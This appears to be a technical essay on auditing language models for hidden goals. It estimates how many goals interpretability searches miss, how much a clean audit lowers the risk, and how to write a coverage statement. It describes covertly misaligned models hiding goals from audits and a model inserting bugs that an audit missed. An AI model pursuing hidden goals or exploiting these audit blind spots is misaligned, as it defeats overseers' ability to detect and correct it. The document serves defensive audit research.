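To measure false alarms, the auditor can run the same search on models without a planted goal. Treutlein's auditor gave both benign models less than a 50% chance of being saboteurs, but with only two models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%.

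Shuffling the data can measure false findings without extra models. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) looks for descriptions of the inputs on which a language model makes errors. It shuffles the errors among the inputs, so that any pattern it then finds must be false. In one setting, the search still found something in 22.6% of the shuffled data sets. Checking each finding on held-out data cut this to 8.4%. An auditor can shuffle the labels that mark which transcripts come from the worrying situation and which from the ordinary sample, then repeat the ranking, reading and testing. The number of "goals" that survive gives an idea of how many findings in the real search are false.

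### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and catching a second sample. If a third of the second sample has tags, the biologists probably tagged about a third of the animals. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of faults in software and the number of relevant articles on a topic.

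An auditor can apply it to two searches of the same model. Suppose one search finds 12 goals, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the searches found 16 different goals, so about 4 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the counts are small. A version adjusted for small samples, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(n_{12}+1) - 1$, gives a total of 19.4 with a standard error of about 3, so any total from 16 to about 25 is plausible.

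*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which uses the method to count infections, states four assumptions, all of which are doubtful for a model's goals. The population must be clearly defined, cases must be matchable between the lists, the lists must be independent, and every case must be equally likely to appear on each list.

Matching the lists is difficult because one may include "wants its users' approval" and the other "avoids disagreement". If the auditor counts these as two goals, the overlap falls from 6 to 5 and the estimate rises from 20 to 24. If the lists contain untested hypotheses, it is also unclear what population is being estimated. False leads usually appear on only one list, so they inflate the estimate. If three of the first search's hypotheses and two of the second's are false, removing them leaves 9 and 8, with 6 shared, and the estimate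 drops from 20 to 12. The auditor should therefore compare only hypotheses that have passed the behavioural tests.

### Why shared training text hides goals from the estimate

The last two assumptions fail when both searches use dictionaries trained on the same text, because a goal that is common in the text is easy for both searches to find and a goal that is rare in it is hard for both.

| Goals | Number | Chance that a search finds each | Expected finds per search | Expected finds by both |
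|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the text | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Rare in the text | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 40 | | 12 | 8.4 |

The estimate is 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17. The two searches together find about 16 goals, so the auditor would conclude that one or two are missing, when in fact 24 are. If the text never activates the 30 rare goals, the estimate is exactly 10, and the auditor could not tell from the counts that they exist.

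Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the doctors who record a diagnosis in the hospital database are often the ones who notify the other registers. A case on one list is therefore more likely to be on the other, which makes the estimate too low. If a case on one list were less likely to be on the other, the estimate would be too high. This could happen to an auditor who pairs two methods because they miss different things, since the methods would have few finds in common even if together they had missed nothing.

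An auditor can't tell from two lists which kind of dependence is present. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that testing for independence takes at least three sources, and the French review recommends at least three but found only one study that used that many. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. An auditor would do best with three or four searches that differ in training text, layer and method. Dictionaries trained on the same text with different random seeds would mostly repeat one search.

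With several searches, a common estimate of the number of goals they all missed is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ goals appeared in exactly one search and $f_2$ in exactly two. If six goals appeared once and three appeared twice, the estimate would be six more. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to estimate how many useful changes to a prompt a search has yet to find. It warns that the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what its own sampling methods could have produced. For an auditor, the estimate therefore leaves out any goal that none of the searches could have found.

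A related calculation estimates how often undiscovered misbehaviour will occur in use. If $s$ kinds of misbehaviour each turned up exactly once in $n$ conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about $s/n$. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tested this rule for software bugs on simulated data, and the average estimate was never below the true value. With 25 simulated encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true value was 27.7%.

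Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 ordinary conversations and finds four kinds of misbehaviour exactly once each. The chance that another conversation contains a new kind is then about 0.04%, or about 4,000 such conversations a day for a model with 10 million daily conversations. This estimate assumes that the sample resembles real use and that the reader notices every instance of misbehaviour, so it also misses a well-hidden goal.

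### What an empty result is worth

An auditor who finds two goals and knows that recall is 0.17 can estimate the total as 2 / 0.17, or about 12. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) corrects audit results for a known detection rate this way, but notes that the correction is an estimate, not a bound. The correction doesn't help when the search finds nothing, because zero divided by any recall is zero.

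The auditor then needs a prior, the probability that the model had a hidden goal before anyone searched. If the prior is $p$ and recall is $r$, the probability after a clean search is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

| Prior | Recall 0.1 | Recall 0.5 | Recall 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |

With a prior of 10%, a clean search with recall 0.5 lowers the probability to about 5%, while one with recall 0.1 lowers it only to about 9%. At the 17% recall from the four steps, the probability is 8.5%, which would hardly justify changing any decision about the model.

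The prior has to come from outside the search. Anthropic partly relies on its experience with earlier models, which it believes would have shown warning signs if they had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from the previous model was larger than usual. Two auditors with different priors will draw different conclusions from the same search, so it is better to publish the recall and let readers apply their own prior.

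A second search that finds nothing is usually weaker evidence than the first. If two searches each have recall 0.5 and their misses are independent, a 10% prior probability of a hidden goal falls to 5.3% after the first search and 2.7% after the second. But if half of all hidden goals are easy to find, with recall 0.9 in either search, and half are hard, with recall 0.1, then average recall is still 0.5 but both searches miss a goal 41% of the time. The second search finds only 18% of the goals the first missed, and the probability falls only to 4.4% after both. Further searches of the same kind would mostly confirm that the model has no easy-to-find goals.

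### How far bottom-up search can widen the candidate set

Bottom-up search can find goals that nobody had proposed. Two small examples are the AI-regulation case in AuditBench and the law-and-order framing that Wu and Che found in Qwen.

How much a dictionary search adds depends on its recall for goals the auditor hadn't thought of. Suppose the auditor's own list already covers 60% of the goals a model might have. A search that finds 17% of the rest brings coverage to 67%, and one that finds half of the rest brings it to 80%. Recall on these goals is probably lower than average, because the person who has to recognise them is the one who didn't think of them. To measure it, a team could write down every hypothesis it can think of before opening the dictionary, then calculate recall only on the planted goals missing from that list.

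No search of this kind can show that the list is complete. It can miss a habit that no feature represents. It can also miss what the reader can't name, so the problem of unconceived alternatives returns when someone interprets the features. An auditor can partly get around this second limit by steering with latents that have no clear label. If the model's behaviour gets worse, the auditor knows that the latent matters even without a name for it, though someone still has to recognise the new behaviour as bad.

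Whether this is enough in practice depends partly on which goals are most dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, where the model is misaligned in most of what it does, from misalignment that appears only in narrow situations. It considers the coherent kind more severe, since the model could use its best opportunities and coordinate small actions across conversations. The coherent kind should also be easier to find, because more inputs evoke it. On this view, an incomplete search tends to miss the less dangerous goals, and monitoring during use can catch many of those. Monitoring did detect the bug-writing model that the audit missed.

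Anthropic also cautions that a coherently misaligned model would probably have shown its misalignment during training, which would have penalised what the developers could see. Any misalignment that survived is therefore more likely to be careful and covert. The most dangerous goals could then be among the hardest to evoke in an audit, even though they are active in more situations. Anthropic is only moderately confident that Mythos Preview cannot keep such a goal secret. A narrow goal can also do great harm if the situation that triggers it gives the model a good opportunity, such as access to important research.

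A dictionary has some advantage against a covert model, because a goal can show up in the activations while the model behaves well. But nobody has shown high recall on models that hide their goals, and the AuditBench results suggest that recall is low for the harder kinds of training. Bottom-up search is therefore good enough to supply hypotheses, since each confirmed one is useful even if the search misses others. It isn't good enough to clear a model for a use where one hidden goal could do severe damage, unless other safeguards would still work if the search missed it.

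### A coverage statement

A result such as "no hidden goals found" means little without a description of the search. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary questioning of language models, where what an auditor observes depends on the number of calls, the configuration and the method of extracting items from the answers.

Wu and Che provide much of what is needed. Besides the width and training text of their atlases, they state that they read each model at 60% of its depth and that the FVU was 0.31 to 0.53 for models in the panel. For the models left out of the panel it was 0.59 and 0.73. They also limit their claim about Qwen to the panel and the prompts they used. An invented statement for a full audit could look like this:

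| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3 of the chat model, compared with its base model |
| Layer | Layer 20 of 32 only |
| Training text | 2 billion tokens: 60% the model's own chat replies, 30% agent transcripts, 10% web text |
| Width | 1 million latents, of which 900,000 were active at least once in the training text |
| L0 | 80 |
| Reconstruction | FVU 0.25 on chat and 0.40 on agent transcripts; average KL divergence 0.2 nats |
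| Prompts | 5,000 prompts in 40 situations; none with memory that lasts across sessions |
| Ranking | Top 100 latents by rise since the base model, by contrast with ordinary prompts and by effect on the next token |
| Reading and testing | Two readers, 280 distinct latents, 60 hypotheses tested |
| Recall on planted goals | 7 of 14 (95% interval 23% to 77%), all planted through example conversations |
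| False alarms | 2 of 10 models without a planted goal (95% interval 3% to 56%) |

Each entry should help a reader work out what the search could have missed. With 900,000 working latents, the frequency rule suggests that a goal active on fewer than about one token in 900,000 of the training text probably has no latent. The two FVU figures indicate that the search was weaker on agents than on chat, which matters if customers will mostly use the model as an agent. The entry on prompts shows that the search can't support any claim about behaviour that develops over several sessions.

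The auditor could then write: "We found no hidden goal. Our search found half of the goals we planted, and it may miss a larger share of goals that arise in other ways. For a reader who thought a hidden goal 10% likely beforehand, this result lowers the probability to about 5%, or to between 2.5% and 8% given uncertainty about recall." The auditor shouldn't write that the model has no hidden goals, or that the dictionary covers 75% of what the model represents because the FVU is 0.25.

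The statement should also list the changes that would call for a new search. Anthropic notes that the behaviour its audit missed didn't occur in its current internal use, but could if a new tool created the right conditions. In the invented audit, such changes would include further training and giving the model a memory that lasts across sessions.
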